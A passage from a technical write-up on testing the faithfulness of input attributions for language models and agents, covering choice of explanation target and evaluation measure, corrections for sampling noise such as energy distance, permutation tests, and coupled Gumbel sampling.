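|---|---|---|---|
| XSUM summaries, C-LIME | 0.68–0.95 | 0.43–0.58 | 0.58–0.72 |
| XSUM summaries, L-SHAP | 0.63–0.93 | 0.40–0.57 | 0.53–0.68 |
| SQuAD answers, C-LIME | 0.70–0.90 | 0.37–0.39 | 0.82–0.86 |
| SQuAD answers, L-SHAP | 0.77–0.89 | 0.44–0.47 | 0.77–0.81 |

Some of the agreement among the text-based targets probably arises because all five compare the original output with the same regenerated output. A removal that leaves the text unchanged therefore affects none of them, though it can still lower the log-probability.

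Scoring summaries with the same network that generated them doesn't guarantee agreement with log-probability. BARTScore and the SHAP score both used DistilBART as their auxiliary model, but on DistilBART's own summaries their C-LIME attributions agreed least with those for log-probability (0.43 and 0.46).

Cosine similarity gives more weight to large scores, while a rank correlation counts the order of two irrelevant words as much as the order of the two most important ones. This may explain the large gap between the two measures on SQuAD. The answer to a question such as where a singer was born depends on a few words, and the targets may agree on those words but rank the rest differently. That disagreement would have little effect on a deletion curve that stops early.

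Attributions can differ depending on the target, even if all the targets come from the model's probabilities. Nguyen had a small open model, OLMoE, answer 120 factual questions in at most 16 tokens, then used the same attribution method to explain each answer token three times, with its logit, log-probability and probability as the targets.

| Targets | Rank correlation | Overlap of the five highest-ranked prompt tokens |
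|---|---|---|
| Logit and log-probability | 0.57 | 60% |
| Logit and probability | 0.62 | 54% |
| Log-probability and probability | 0.47 | 43% |

The difference in the last row arises even though a token's probability and log-probability always rise and fall together. It comes from the attribution method, integrated gradients, which moves the input in small steps from a blank version to the real one and adds up how much each input token contributes to the change in the target. Suppose the answer token's probability rises from 0.01 to 0.10 in the first half of this path, entirely because of one word, and from 0.10 to 0.90 in the second half, entirely because of another. The first word then contributes slightly more than the second in log-probability (ln 10 = 2.3 versus ln 9 = 2.2), but far less in probability (0.09 versus 0.80).

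Using OLMoE may exaggerate these differences. It sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks, and switching between them changes the output abruptly, which gradients do not capture. The scores from integrated gradients should add up to the total change in the target, but on 60 of the questions, Nguyen found that they were off by a median of 47% of that change, even with 200 steps along the path. Some of the disagreement between targets may therefore be numerical error.

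Nguyen varied only the explanation target in this experiment. The correlations show that the attributions differ, but not how a deletion test would rank them.

### Changing the evaluation measure

Monteiro Paes and colleagues also scored the same attributions with several evaluation measures. For each of the six targets, they used the C-LIME attributions on DistilBART's XSUM summaries to remove the highest-ranked units until at least 20% of the tokens were gone. They plotted the resulting changes in log-probability, BERTScore and the SHAP summariser score.

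For each evaluation measure, the attribution that used the same measure as its explanation target generally had the highest curve. Attributions for log-probability also did well under the other two measures, so Monteiro Paes and colleagues recommend log-probability as the target when it is available. Among the targets that need only text, BERTScore came closest to log-probability, followed closely by cosine similarity. The SHAP score did worse, although the SHAP library offers it as the substitute for models that return only text. The pattern was similar for L-SHAP and for Flan-T5-Large on SQuAD.

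Log-probability may do well across measures because it changes gradually. A text-based target stays constant until the model picks a different word, so it can't rank two removals that both leave the output unchanged. The three evaluation measures are also similar, since all reward keeping the original text or its meaning. Monteiro Paes and colleagues did not test edit distance or task success. In the flight-booking example with a firm switch to other tools, an attribution for log-probability would rank *u*₁ first and get the lower area when task success is the measure.

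In another experiment, they changed both the target and the evaluation measure. They prompted Granite-3.3, an 8-billion-parameter model, to rank the parts of an article by how important they were to the model's own summary, and compared this self-ranking with C-LIME and L-SHAP. The table shows the areas under the deletion curve for deletions of up to 20% of the tokens.

| Articles | Target and evaluation measure | C-LIME | L-SHAP | Self-ranking |
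|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSUM | Log-probability | 18.9 | 19.0 | 9.5 |
| XSUM | BARTScore | 15.4 | 14.4 | 12.4 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | Log-probability | 17.3 | 17.4 | 7.1 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | BARTScore | 11.9 | 11.0 | 8.9 |

The self-ranking comes last in every row, but the size of the gap depends on the measure. C-LIME's area is about twice the self-ranking's under log-probability on XSUM, but only 24% larger under BARTScore. The comparison also favours C-LIME and L-SHAP, because they use each row's evaluation measure as their target, while the self-ranking uses no measure. The order of C-LIME and L-SHAP reverses with the measure, though a lead of 0.1 under log-probability is too small to mean much.

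A survey gave a different result from the curves. Monteiro Paes and colleagues showed pairs of highlighted articles to 88 machine learning practitioners and asked which highlighting better explained how DistilBART had produced its summary. Participants chose the BERTScore version in 57% of answers and the log-probability version in 35%, and saw no difference in the rest. The 95% confidence interval for the 57% figure starts at 50%, so the evidence is modest. The result was clearer when participants were asked which version they preferred, at 64% to 31%.

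These answers show which explanations people find convincing. A reader can judge whether the highlighted words look relevant, but not whether the model used them. Monteiro Paes and colleagues make the same distinction and treat the curves as the more direct test of faithfulness.

All of these models are from 2025 or earlier, and their outputs were short, typically a sentence or a phrase. In a long agent trajectory, the wording, actions and outcome can change separately, so measures may disagree more often.

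### Matching the test to the target

Nguyen proposes a general rule for such tests, which is to perturb only the inputs that receive attribution scores, hold everything else fixed, and record the change in the quantity the attribution explains. For a whole generated answer, this means removing parts of the prompt and re-scoring the original answer instead of generating a new one.

The reason for the rule is that a low score on a mismatched test could mean either that the attribution is wrong or that the two measures depend on different inputs. In the flight booking with the firm switch to other tools, an attribution for log-probability correctly ranks *u*₁ first, but this ranking gets the lower area under task success because log-probability and success depend on different inputs.

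Nguyen applied the rule to the OLMoE attributions, with both the question and the model's earlier answer tokens as inputs. The attributions beat random rankings for 91% of the answer tokens under deletion and 78% under insertion. Their lead over random correlated only weakly with the numerical error of integrated gradients (rank correlations of −0.26 and −0.22). An attribution with a large numerical error can therefore still rank inputs usefully, which is a good reason to test it by perturbation.

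The main objection is that a matched test favours methods that measure the same quantity in the same way. Leave-one-out is the clearest case. It ranks each unit by the divergence *D*(−*i*) after its removal, so under the same measure the first point of its deletion curve is

$$D_1=\max_i D(-i),$$

and no other ranking can have a higher one. With two units, no ranking can beat its whole curve, because the last point is the same for all. AgentSHAP's test, which reused the similarity scores that had produced the attribution, had this problem.

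Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, raise the same issue for Value Zeroing, a method that blanks each token's internal representation in turn and measures the effect. They argue that it should in theory be the best possible method if the test measures the change in probability. This holds for the first removal, and for later ones if the tokens' effects add up, but not if two tokens carry the same information. Their own test recorded how often the model's classification flipped, which they note may weaken the advantage. Value Zeroing still had the highest average deletion area with Llama-3.1-8B (0.29), but attention weights beat it with Mistral-7B (0.30 against 0.28).

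This advantage is fair if the tester only wants to know which inputs affect one particular quantity, because measuring that quantity directly is a sensible way to find out. It becomes a problem when a tester compares methods with different targets, uses one method's target as the evaluation measure, and presents the winner as the most faithful method in general.

The rule is also hard to follow when the quantity of interest takes a lot of computation. If C-LIME used task success as its target on a prompt with 20 units and ten runs per unit, it would need 200 complete trajectories. One attribution would then take about 85 million tokens, at the average of 426,000 tokens per run in the coding experiments described earlier. A tester may therefore compute the attribution with a target that takes less computation and use task success only for the curve. This breaks Nguyen's rule, but it is a useful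 test of whether the attribution also identifies the inputs that matter for success.

Other attribution tools make similar compromises. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) describes a variant for open models that computes the log-probability of one output sentence in a single pass, without generating any text. *Explaining Large Language Models with gSMILE* (2025) instead generates a new output for every perturbed prompt and uses the Word Mover's Distance, which is the smallest total distance that the words of one text must travel in embedding space to become the words of the other. *RoPE-LIME* (2026) avoids these repeated runs by computing probabilities with an open-source substitute for the closed model. Re-scoring with the substitute would test whether the attribution describes the substitute, so a tester who wants to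 know whether it describes the closed model has to query that model.

### What cross-evaluation can settle

In a full cross-evaluation, the tester computes attributions for several targets and scores each attribution under several measures. If one attribution method scores best under every measure, including those that match its competitors' targets, the choice of measure doesn't explain its lead.

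Monteiro Paes and colleagues used log-probability to evaluate two attribution methods, PartitionSHAP and C-LIME. PartitionSHAP's target was log-probability and C-LIME's was BERTScore, so the test favoured PartitionSHAP. C-LIME nevertheless had the higher curve for the most important tokens, both for DistilBART on XSUM and for Flan-T5-Large on SQuAD. Its lead must come from something other than the target, such as how it fits its scores or divides the text into phrases.

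A cross-evaluation can also show that no method wins under every measure. In the flight booking, leave-one-out produces method B's ranking when its target is edit distance and method A's ranking when its target is task success, so each method wins under its own measure. No further deletion test can decide between them, because the answer depends on whether the choice of tools or the choice of flight matters more. The tester has to settle that by stating what the explanation is for.

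### The replacement for deleted inputs

Two deletion tests can also disagree because they replace the deleted inputs differently. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, tested more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 photographs with an image classifier. They kept the divergence measure the same and changed only what replaced the deleted pixels, such as noise, a constant colour or local averages. The ranking of the methods under deletion changed considerably with the replacement.

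The way inputs are perturbed can change which attributions look faithful, even for a linear model, whose output is a weighted sum of its inputs. Setting input *xᵢ* to zero changes the output by *wᵢxᵢ*, where *wᵢ* is its weight. Adding random noise to the input changes the output by *wᵢ* times the noise, whatever the value of *xᵢ*. If two inputs have weights 2 and 1 and values 1 and 3, setting each to zero changes the output by 2 and 3 respectively, so the second input matters more. Adding 0.5 to each changes the output by 1 and 0.5, so the first matters more. Methods that multiply the gradient by the input are therefore optimal when inputs are set to zero, and methods that use the gradient alone are optimal when noise is added.

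The ranking under insertion depended much less on the filler. Picard and colleagues don't consider this a sign of reliability, because about 80% of the insertion score came from steps at which the image was still mostly filler and unlike anything the classifier normally processes. At those steps, the test rewards whichever attribution first makes the image recognisable again. They also found that the classifier confidently assigned a class to pictures made only of filler, so most fillers don't remove all the evidence.

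Their experiments cover only images, but a tester working with prompts must also choose whether to drop words or replace them. Monteiro Paes and colleagues dropped them, and found no measurable benefit from substituting plausible words from a language model. The choice of filler could still affect how attribution methods rank, so a tester who compares divergence measures should use the same filler throughout.

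### The number of words that remain

Some tests remove different amounts of text for different attributions. This happened with Soft-NC and Soft-NS, the two scores that Zhao and Shan used to evaluate ReAGent. Instead of removing tokens in order of rank, these scores use each attribution score *sᵢ*, between 0 and 1, as a probability. For Soft-NS, the tester keeps each token with probability *sᵢ* and blanks it otherwise. Let *H* be the Hellinger distance between the next-token distributions on the full and the thinned input, and *H*₀ the distance when every token is blank. Then

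$$\text{Soft-NS}=\frac{\max(0,\;H_0-H)}{H_0}.$$

A high value means the kept tokens preserve the model's prediction. Soft-NC instead keeps each token with probability 1 − *sᵢ* and reports *H*/*H*₀.

Huang and Chan point out that an attribution with higher scores keeps more tokens, even if it ranks them identically. For example, scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 keep 1.8 of three tokens on average, while scores of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 keep only 0.6. The table gives some of their results for film reviews with Llama-3.1-8B. Grad-ELLM is their own attribution method.

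| Attribution | Soft-NS | Average number of words kept |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 0.138 | 62 |
| Random scores | 0.132 | 80 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.089 | 18 |
| Attention weights | 0.052 | 17 |
| Value Zeroing | 0.032 | 8 |

Random scores came second out of eight because they kept the most text. To correct this, Huang and Chan raise all scores of an attribution to a power *α*, chosen so that

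$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}s_i^{\alpha}=\pi,$$

where *m* is the number of tokens and *π* is the share to keep. They repeat the test for values of *π* from 0.05 to 0.95 and compute the area under the resulting curve. With this correction, random scores had the lowest average Soft-NS on both models they tested. The Hellinger distance was the same before and after, so the divergence measure didn't cause the change in ranking.

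The correction works less well for Soft-NC. Random scores still had a higher average than three of the eight attribution methods on one model and two on the other. On one model, a single data set of yes-or-no questions also dominates the average. Soft-NC can exceed 1, and it ranged from 1.56 to 2.40 on this data set, while no method exceeded 0.82 on the other four. Grad-ELLM has the best average over all five data sets and Value Zeroing ranks eighth out of nine, but without the yes-or-no questions Value Zeroing would rank first and Grad-ELLM fourth.

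Huang and Chan used flipped classifications as the measure in their deletion test, removing tokens in order of rank, 5% at a time. ReAGent, which had led almost every comparison in Zhao and Shan's own tests, did no better than chance. Its average area was 0.237 for Llama and 0.233 for Mistral, compared with 0.231 and 0.238 for random scores. The change of measure is only one possible reason, because the two studies also used different models and different ways of removing tokens, and Huang and Chan ran ReAGent with reduced settings to save computation.

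### Telling real attributions from random ones

Random attributions can also be used to test the measures. Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, did this for text classifiers, before the current generation of language models. They paired attributions from standard methods with random scores for the same text and counted how often each measure gave the real attribution the better score. They tested two classifiers, BERT and a smaller convolutional network (CNN), on three data sets of film reviews and news, with 8,000 pairs for each combination of classifier and data set.

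| Measure | BERT | CNN |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the label flips after removal of the top token | 8.1% | 10.5% |
| Share of tokens removed before the label flips | 67.6% | 64.0% |
| Average loss of probability when the top tokens are missing | 76.7% | 75.5% |
| Average loss of probability when only the top tokens remain | 73.6% | 75.1% |
| Correlation between scores and the effect of removing each token | 66.9% | 71.0% |
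| Correlation between scores and probability as tokens return | 73.3% | 74.9% |

The first measure scores far below 50% because removing one token rarely flips the label, so the real and random attributions usually tie. The second measure avoids most ties but still uses only the point where the label flips. Measures that use probabilities generally did better, although with BERT one of them was slightly worse than the share of tokens removed.

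The choice of attributions may have favored the probability measures, because most of the real attributions explained the same quantity, the probability of the predicted class. Chan and colleagues also had to assume that a real attribution is usually more faithful than a random one, which is reasonable on average but not certain for any single text.

Measures that all rank real attributions above random ones can still differ on which real one is best. Chan and colleagues compared four attribution methods on the film review "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well". Measured by the loss of probability when only the top tokens remain, removing one word at a time was the best method and LIME, from which C-LIME derives, was the worst. Measured by the share of tokens removed before the prediction flips, the order of these two was reversed.

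### Agent trajectories

None of these experiments compares all five families of measures, and none tests an agent that acts over many steps. Monteiro Paes and colleagues cover likelihood and semantic similarity on short texts, while Huang and Chan cover next-token distributions and changes of label. It is therefore unknown how often edit distance and task success would give conflicting results for real attributions on agent tasks.

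A tester can check how the choice of measure affects the ranking of attributions for a particular agent with little computation beyond the deletion test. Exact match, edit distance, semantic similarity and task success can all use the same regenerated trajectories, if the tester saves every action and observation along with the final state of the environment. Likelihood needs extra re-scoring passes over the original trajectory, but no new runs. Because the filler, the removed units and the sampled runs are identical for the first four measures, any difference in how these rank the attributions comes from the measure. The attributions should include a random ranking of the inputs, because a measure that doesn't distinguish it from the others provides too little information to rank them.

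## Separating the effect of a perturbation from sampling noise

Repeated runs on the same input differ, so a tester who removes a sentence from an agent's prompt can't attribute the whole change in the trajectory to the removal. To measure the removal's effect, the tester has to run the agent several times on each version of the prompt and compare the distances between the two groups of runs with the distances within each group.

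### Self-divergence and its correction

Let *Y* and *Y*₂ be two independent rollouts on the intact input, *Y*′ and *Y*₂′ two independent rollouts on the perturbed input, and *d* any distance between two outputs. Three averages matter:

- the self-divergence, E[*d*(*Y*, *Y*₂)], which is the average distance between two original runs
- the cross-distance, E[*d*(*Y*, *Y*′)], which is the average distance between an original and a perturbed run
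- the spread, E[*d*(*Y*′, *Y*₂′)], which is the average distance between two perturbed runs

A tester can correct for sampling noise by subtracting the self-divergence from the cross-distance. The deletion curve then starts at 0, but the ranking of attributions stays the same because every point of every curve shifts by the same amount.

The result can also be negative when the removal has a real effect. Suppose an agent books flight A12 in 60% of runs and A21 in 40%, and after a removal it always books A12. Under exact match on the flight, the self-divergence is 0.48 and the cross-distance is 0.40. The original runs differ more from each other than from the perturbed runs, because the perturbed runs do not vary.

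The full correction therefore subtracts the spread as well:

$$D_{\text{corr}} = 2\,\mathbb{E}[d(Y,Y')]-\mathbb{E}[d(Y,Y_2)]-\mathbb{E}[d(Y',Y_2')].$$

In the example, this gives 0.80 − 0.48 − 0 = 0.32. If the removal has no effect, all three averages are equal and the result is 0.

The correction can reverse the ranking of two perturbations. Suppose an agent's replies to a travel request have a self-divergence of 0.42, and the tester deletes either the list of preferred airlines or the travel date. Deleting the airlines makes the replies slightly more varied. Deleting the date makes them more alike, because the agent then nearly always asks for it.

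| Deleted input | Cross-distance | Spread | Cross-distance minus self-divergence | Full correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred airlines | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Travel date | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.24 |

The airlines matter more than the date when measured by cross-distance, but the date matters twice as much as the airlines after the full correction. An attribution that ranks the date first would therefore have a lower first point on the uncorrected deletion curve, and a higher one on the corrected curve, than an attribution that ranks the airlines first.

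The tester should estimate the self-divergence and the spread from pairs of different runs. Comparing a run with itself always gives 0, which lowers the average. With five runs per condition, including these zeros lowers a self-divergence of 0.42 to 0.34. A removal with no effect would then get a corrected value of about 0.17, which is higher than the value for the airlines in the example. Without the zeros, the corrected value is right on average, though it may fall slightly below 0 by chance.

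The difference in success rates and the KL divergence don't need this correction, since both are 0 when the two conditions behave identically, though their estimates still contain sampling noise.

### Energy distance and maximum mean discrepancy

Statisticians call the corrected quantity the energy distance. *Energy distance and kernel mean embeddings for two-sample survival testing* (2019) gives the formula for points in ordinary space, where *d* is the straight-line (Euclidean) distance. In that case, the energy distance is 0 only if the two distributions are identical.

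Machine learning researchers developed a similar quantity, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It uses a kernel *k*, a function that is large when two outputs are similar:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(Y,Y_2)]+\mathbb{E}[k(Y',Y_2')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[k(Y,Y')].$$

*Equivalence of distance-based and RKHS-based statistics in hypothesis testing* (2012) shows that energy distances are maximum mean discrepancies (MMDs) with a kernel built from the distance between sample points. With the usual form of this kernel, the energy distance is twice the squared MMD. Plots of the two measures therefore show the same information on different scales. As with probability and log-probability, the choice of scale can change which attribution has the larger area under its curve.

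The 2012 paper *Hypothesis testing using pairwise distances and associated kernels (with Appendix)* states the equivalence for distances "of negative type", a condition that guarantees the corrected quantity is never negative. Exact match and Euclidean distance meet it, but edit distance does not.

With edit distance, the corrected value can be negative even when the two conditions have no trajectory in common. Suppose an agent with two tools originally runs either "search, check" or "check, search", with equal probability. After a removal, it runs "search", "search, check, search" or "check, search, check", each in a third of runs. Every original run is one edit away from every perturbed run, so the cross-distance is 1. Any two different runs from the same condition are two edits apart, so the average distance between two independent runs is 1 for the original condition (the self-divergence)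 and 4/3 for the perturbed condition (the spread). The corrected value is therefore 2 − 1 − 4/3 = −1/3. Such cases may be rare in practice, but a clearly negative value under edit distance is not always an estimation error.

For exact match, the formula simplifies to

$$D_{\text{corr}}=\sum_y\big(P(y)-P'(y)\big)^2,$$

where *P* and *P*′ are the output distributions before and after the removal. This works for flight numbers and option letters. For long texts, nearly every output is unique, so each probability is tiny and the sum is close to 0 whatever the tester removes.

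Cosine distance has a different weakness, because its corrected value depends only on the average embeddings. If *μ* and *μ*′ are the averages for the original and perturbed outputs, with each embedding scaled to length 1 before averaging, that value is ‖*μ* − *μ*′‖². It is 0 whenever the averages coincide, even if a removal makes the replies scatter more widely around the same average. Replacing cosine distance with the Euclidean distance between the same vectors solves this without new runs.

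### A permutation test for perturbed prompts

Even a corrected value above 0 may be due to chance, so the tester needs to know how large it would be if the removal had no effect. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, propose a test for this that they call distribution-based perturbation analysis. It needs only the output texts and an embedding model:

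1. Sample *k* outputs on the original prompt and *k* on the perturbed prompt.
2. Compute the cosine similarity of every pair of original outputs, and of every pair made up of one original and one perturbed output. With *k* = 10, this gives 45 similarities within the original condition and 100 across conditions.
3. Compare the two sets of similarities using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. The result is the effect size.
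4. Pool all 2*k* outputs, split them at random into two groups of *k*, and compute the effect size again. Repeat this *B* times.
5. Count how often a random split gives an effect size at least as large as the real one. The p-value is (1 + count)/(1 + *B*).

If the perturbation has no effect, it doesn't matter which outputs are labeled "perturbed", so the distance between the original and perturbed groups should be typical of the distances between random splits of the same outputs. The test needs no new runs because the random splits reuse the existing outputs, and it works with any distance, including the corrected quantity above.

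The Jensen–Shannon divergence here compares two sets of similarity scores. In the earlier section on likelihood, it compared the probabilities of the outputs themselves.

The permutation test has to shuffle the outputs. An earlier version of the paper, *Quantifying perturbation impacts for large language models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2024), shuffled the similarity scores instead. The scores are not independent, because each output appears in many pairs. With ten outputs per condition, one unusual output in the original condition affects 9 of the 45 similarity scores within that condition. Shuffling the scores separately does not preserve this dependence, so the p-values can be wrong. The 2025 version corrects the error.

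The effect size can miss a change because it leaves out the similarities between perturbed outputs. Suppose an agent books A12 or A21 with equal probability, and after a removal always books A12. Two original runs match half the time, and so do an original and a perturbed run. Apart from sampling noise, the two sets of similarities are the same, so the effect size is 0 even though the agent's behavior has changed. The corrected quantity is 2 × 0.5 − 0.5 − 0 = 0.5, because it also includes the spread among perturbed runs.

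### The persona experiment

Rauba and colleagues tried out the test by asking language models a healthcare question with and without an instruction such as "Act as a doctor" in front of it. They expected no change for four medical personas (doctor, nurse, medical practitioner and medical supervisor) and a change for four others (comedian, robot from the future, reviewer for the NeurIPS conference and child).

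The two larger models partly followed this pattern. No medical persona had a significant effect (p < 0.05) on GPT-4 or GPT-3.5. Of the four non-medical personas, two had a significant effect on GPT-4 and three on GPT-3.5. Rauba and colleagues see no such pattern in the seven smaller models and conclude that these models are less robust. But Llama-3.1-8B fits the pattern as well as GPT-3.5 does, with significant effects for three non-medical personas and no medical ones.

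Eight tests at the 5% level have a 34% chance of at least one false positive, if they are independent and no persona has an effect. Rauba and colleagues recommend the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. With eight tests the threshold is 0.00625, and at most one of the three results for GPT-3.5 falls below it. Checking all twenty points of a deletion curve would require a threshold of 0.0025.

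The effect sizes are hard to interpret without the p-values. The medical personas had effect sizes of 0.17 to 0.25 on the two larger models, but none was statistically significant. Two finite samples of similarities always differ somewhat, so the Jensen–Shannon divergence between them is above 0 even when the persona has no effect. This would add a positive offset to every point on a deletion curve.

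The paper's appendix repeats the persona experiment with other embedding models, distances and text measures. The number of significant effects depends heavily on the choice:

| What varied | Choice | Significant effects among eight personas |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding model | text-embedding-ada-002 | 3 |
| | Jasper, Stella, Kalm | 8 with each |
| Distance | Jensen–Shannon divergence | 2 |
| | Euclidean distance, Wasserstein distance | 3 with each |
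| | Energy distance, in three versions | 8 with each |
| Text overlap in place of embeddings | BLEU | 4 |
| | ROUGE-1 | 5 |
| | ROUGE-2 | 4 |
| | ROUGE-L | 1 |

Rauba and colleagues nevertheless describe the patterns as consistent. They are right about the order of the largest effects across distances, as the comedian, the NeurIPS reviewer and the child have the three highest values under all six. Agreement is weaker among embedding models. The effect sizes for ada-002 and Jasper have a rank correlation of only 0.50, and the comedian ranks fourth with ada-002 but second with Jasper.

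The claim does not hold for decisions about significance. "Act as a doctor" has no significant effect with ada-002, but p is below 0.001 with each of the other three embedding models. The paper acknowledges in its main text that p-values and effect sizes are sensitive to the embedding.

Some of the variation may come from the samples. The ada-002 values are identical to those for GPT-3.5 in the main experiment, but the Jensen–Shannon values in the comparison of distances don't match those for either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. The appendix experiments therefore probably don't all use the same outputs. The settings may also have differed, since the doctor's effect size of 0.21 with ada-002 is not significant, while the effect size of 0.03 with Kalm is highly significant. To isolate the effect of the measure, a tester should save one set of outputs and apply every measure to it.

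The energy distances give a significant result even for the medical personas. A valid permutation test has the same rate of false positives with any distance, so if Rauba and colleagues used the same shuffling for all six, the most likely explanation is that the medical personas do change the answers a little, not that the energy distances are oversensitive. The cosine version of the energy distance is 0.01 for the doctor and 0.14 for the child. Almost any change to a prompt shifts some probabilities, so a sensitive enough test will find an effect nearly every time. The size of the corrected distance is therefore more useful for a deletion curve than the p-value, which mainly shows whether there are enough runs to detect the change.

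Prompt length also matters. Rauba and colleagues varied it from 100 to 900 tokens. At 200 tokens, five of the eight personas had a significant effect, and at 800 and 900 tokens none did. Five effects were significant again at 600 tokens, three of them for medical personas, so the decline was not steady. If the result at 800 and 900 tokens holds more widely, removing one sentence from an agent's long prompt may have an effect too small to detect with the same number of runs.

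Another of their experiments suggests a way to choose between divergence measures. They changed patient details that should not affect the medical advice, such as the name, and details that should, such as cholesterol, and counted how often the test found a change in each group. They used this to compare models, but a tester can keep the model fixed and compare measures instead. The best measure may depend on the false positive rate the tester accepts. In their comparison, the best model was Phi-3 at a rate of 1% and Mistral-7B at 5%.

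### Why greedy decoding does not remove the problem

A tester might hope to avoid all this with greedy decoding (temperature 0), where one run per condition seems to be enough.

Greedy decoding can turn a small change in probability into a large change in output, and it can also hide a large change in probability. Suppose an agent chooses flight A12 with probability 0.51 and flight A21 with probability 0.49, and a perturbation reverses the two numbers. Under greedy decoding, the agent switches flights. If another perturbation lowers the probability of A12 from 0.99 to 0.55, the greedy agent still books A12 and the measured divergence is 0. With sampling, the expected share of A12 bookings falls by 2 percentage points in the first case and 44 in the second.

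Changing one word early in a text also changes the text after it, as in an example from *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) where a model writes "butter" instead of "eggs". Edit distance then mostly measures the differences that followed from that one word.

Even greedy runs on the same input can differ, because rounded sums depend on the order of addition, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) notes. In double precision, for example, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6.

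*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* compared the accuracy and length of greedy outputs across twelve combinations of hardware and batch size. Both varied substantially in bfloat16, moderately in FP16 (the other common 16-bit format), and hardly at all at 32-bit precision. The paper therefore recommends 32-bit precision for greedy decoding.

The effect of batching on the output doesn't grow smoothly with the number of requests. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) ran one prompt through Qwen3-8B alone and in four kinds of batch. In a batch of 8 identical prompts, the output differed from the solo run from token 58 onwards. In batches of 32 and 128 identical prompts, and in a batch of 128 mixed prompts, it matched the solo run. A few matching runs therefore don't prove that a system is deterministic, though a test of one prompt can't show how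 often outputs differ.

A tester can check for this by changing the random seed under greedy decoding. The seed should have no influence, so any difference between runs on the same processor must come from how the system groups and schedules requests. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* uses this check and reports no differences between runs of its own system, whose calculations don't depend on the batch. Other remedies are only partial. For example, *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) describes one that brings outputs at different precisions closer together for less than 4% extra latency, but doesn't guarantee that they match.

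If greedy runs on the intact input differ, the tester can measure their self-divergence and correct for it as with sampled runs.

### Coupled sampling with Gumbel noise

Coupled sampling keeps the model's randomness but uses the same random numbers for the original and perturbed runs. Apart from rounding error, any difference between the two outputs then comes from the change in the model's probabilities.

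The usual method relies on the Gumbel-max trick. Let *p*ᵥ be the probability of token *v* at some position in the output. The sampler draws a random number *g*ᵥ for every token in the vocabulary, using *g*ᵥ = −ln(−ln *u*) with *u* uniform between 0 and 1, and picks the token

$$\arg\max_v\,\big(\ln p_v+g_v\big).$$

This selects each token with exactly its probability *p*ᵥ, so the outputs have the same distribution as under ordinary sampling. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) points out that fixing the noise values for every position and token determines the text.

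Suppose an agent chooses A12 with probability 0.6 and A21 with 0.4, and the noise values are 0.2 for A12 and 0.5 for A21. The scores are ln 0.6 + 0.2 = −0.31 and ln 0.4 + 0.5 = −0.42, so the agent books A12. If a removal raises the probability of A12 to 0.7, the scores become −0.16 and −0.70, and the agent still books A12. If a removal lowers the probability to 0.4, the scores become −0.72 and −0.01, and the agent books A21.

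The booking could not have changed when A12 became more likely. In *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) call this property counterfactual stability. With the same noise, the sampler changes its choice only if another token has become more likely relative to the chosen one. Restricting the sampler to the most probable tokens, as top-*p* sampling does, removes this guarantee.

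Chatzi and colleagues tested the effect on real text. They generated answers to 2,000 questions with Llama 3 8B and Ministral 8B, replaced one token in each answer, and had the model regenerate everything after it, once with the original noise and once with fresh noise. For both models, the edit distance to the original answer was lower with the original noise than with fresh noise. This was also true under top-*p* sampling, even though the guarantee does not hold there.

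Texts generated with the same noise can still differ after a perturbation. In one example, a story about a Captain Lyra ends with her alone and full of regret. Chatzi and colleagues changed her name to Maeve in the first sentence and kept the noise the same. The next sentence was identical, but the story now ended with the captain reunited with her lost love. Since the noise was the same, the new name must have shifted the probabilities enough to change the plot. The edit distance between the two stories would still be large, and the tester would have to decide whether such a downstream effect counts as importance.

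A tester who plans ahead can easily reuse the original noise. Chatzi and colleagues save the state of the random number generator at each position and regenerate the noise from it. Setting the same seed is enough if both runs begin at the first output token, but if the tester restarts a run halfway, the generator would use the first token's noise at a later position.

If nobody saved the noise, Ravfogel and colleagues infer it by drawing noise values at each position, conditional on the recorded token getting the highest score. Many sets of noise fit the same text, so the tester should repeat the draw several times. *Gumbel Machine* (McNichols, Scarlatos and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to student essays to generate improved versions that stay close to the originals. It multiplies the noise by a factor *β* to control the similarity. For a deletion test, *β* should be 1, because any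 other value effectively changes the temperature.

Both methods need the model's token probabilities and control over the sampler, so they don't work with services that return only text.

### Success rates and distances under coupling

Coupling has different consequences for a difference in success rates and for an average distance between outputs. The expected difference in success rates depends only on how often each condition succeeds, so it is the same with shared and with separate noise. Only its variance changes. Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, derive the relation for two models, and it applies equally to two prompts. With *R* and *R*′ as the scores of the two runs,

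$$\mathrm{Var}_{\text{separate}}(R-R')=\mathrm{Var}_{\text{shared}}(R-R')+2\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{shared}}(R,R').$$

If the runs tend to succeed and fail together under the same noise, the covariance is positive and sharing the noise reduces the variance. The number of runs needed for a given precision falls in proportion. The table shows the gain when the agent has only two possible answers of one token each, one right and one wrong:

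| Success rate before and after the removal | Variance, separate noise | Variance, shared noise | Runs saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 and 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 24% |
| 0.90 and 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 64% |
| 0.90 and 0.88 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 90% |

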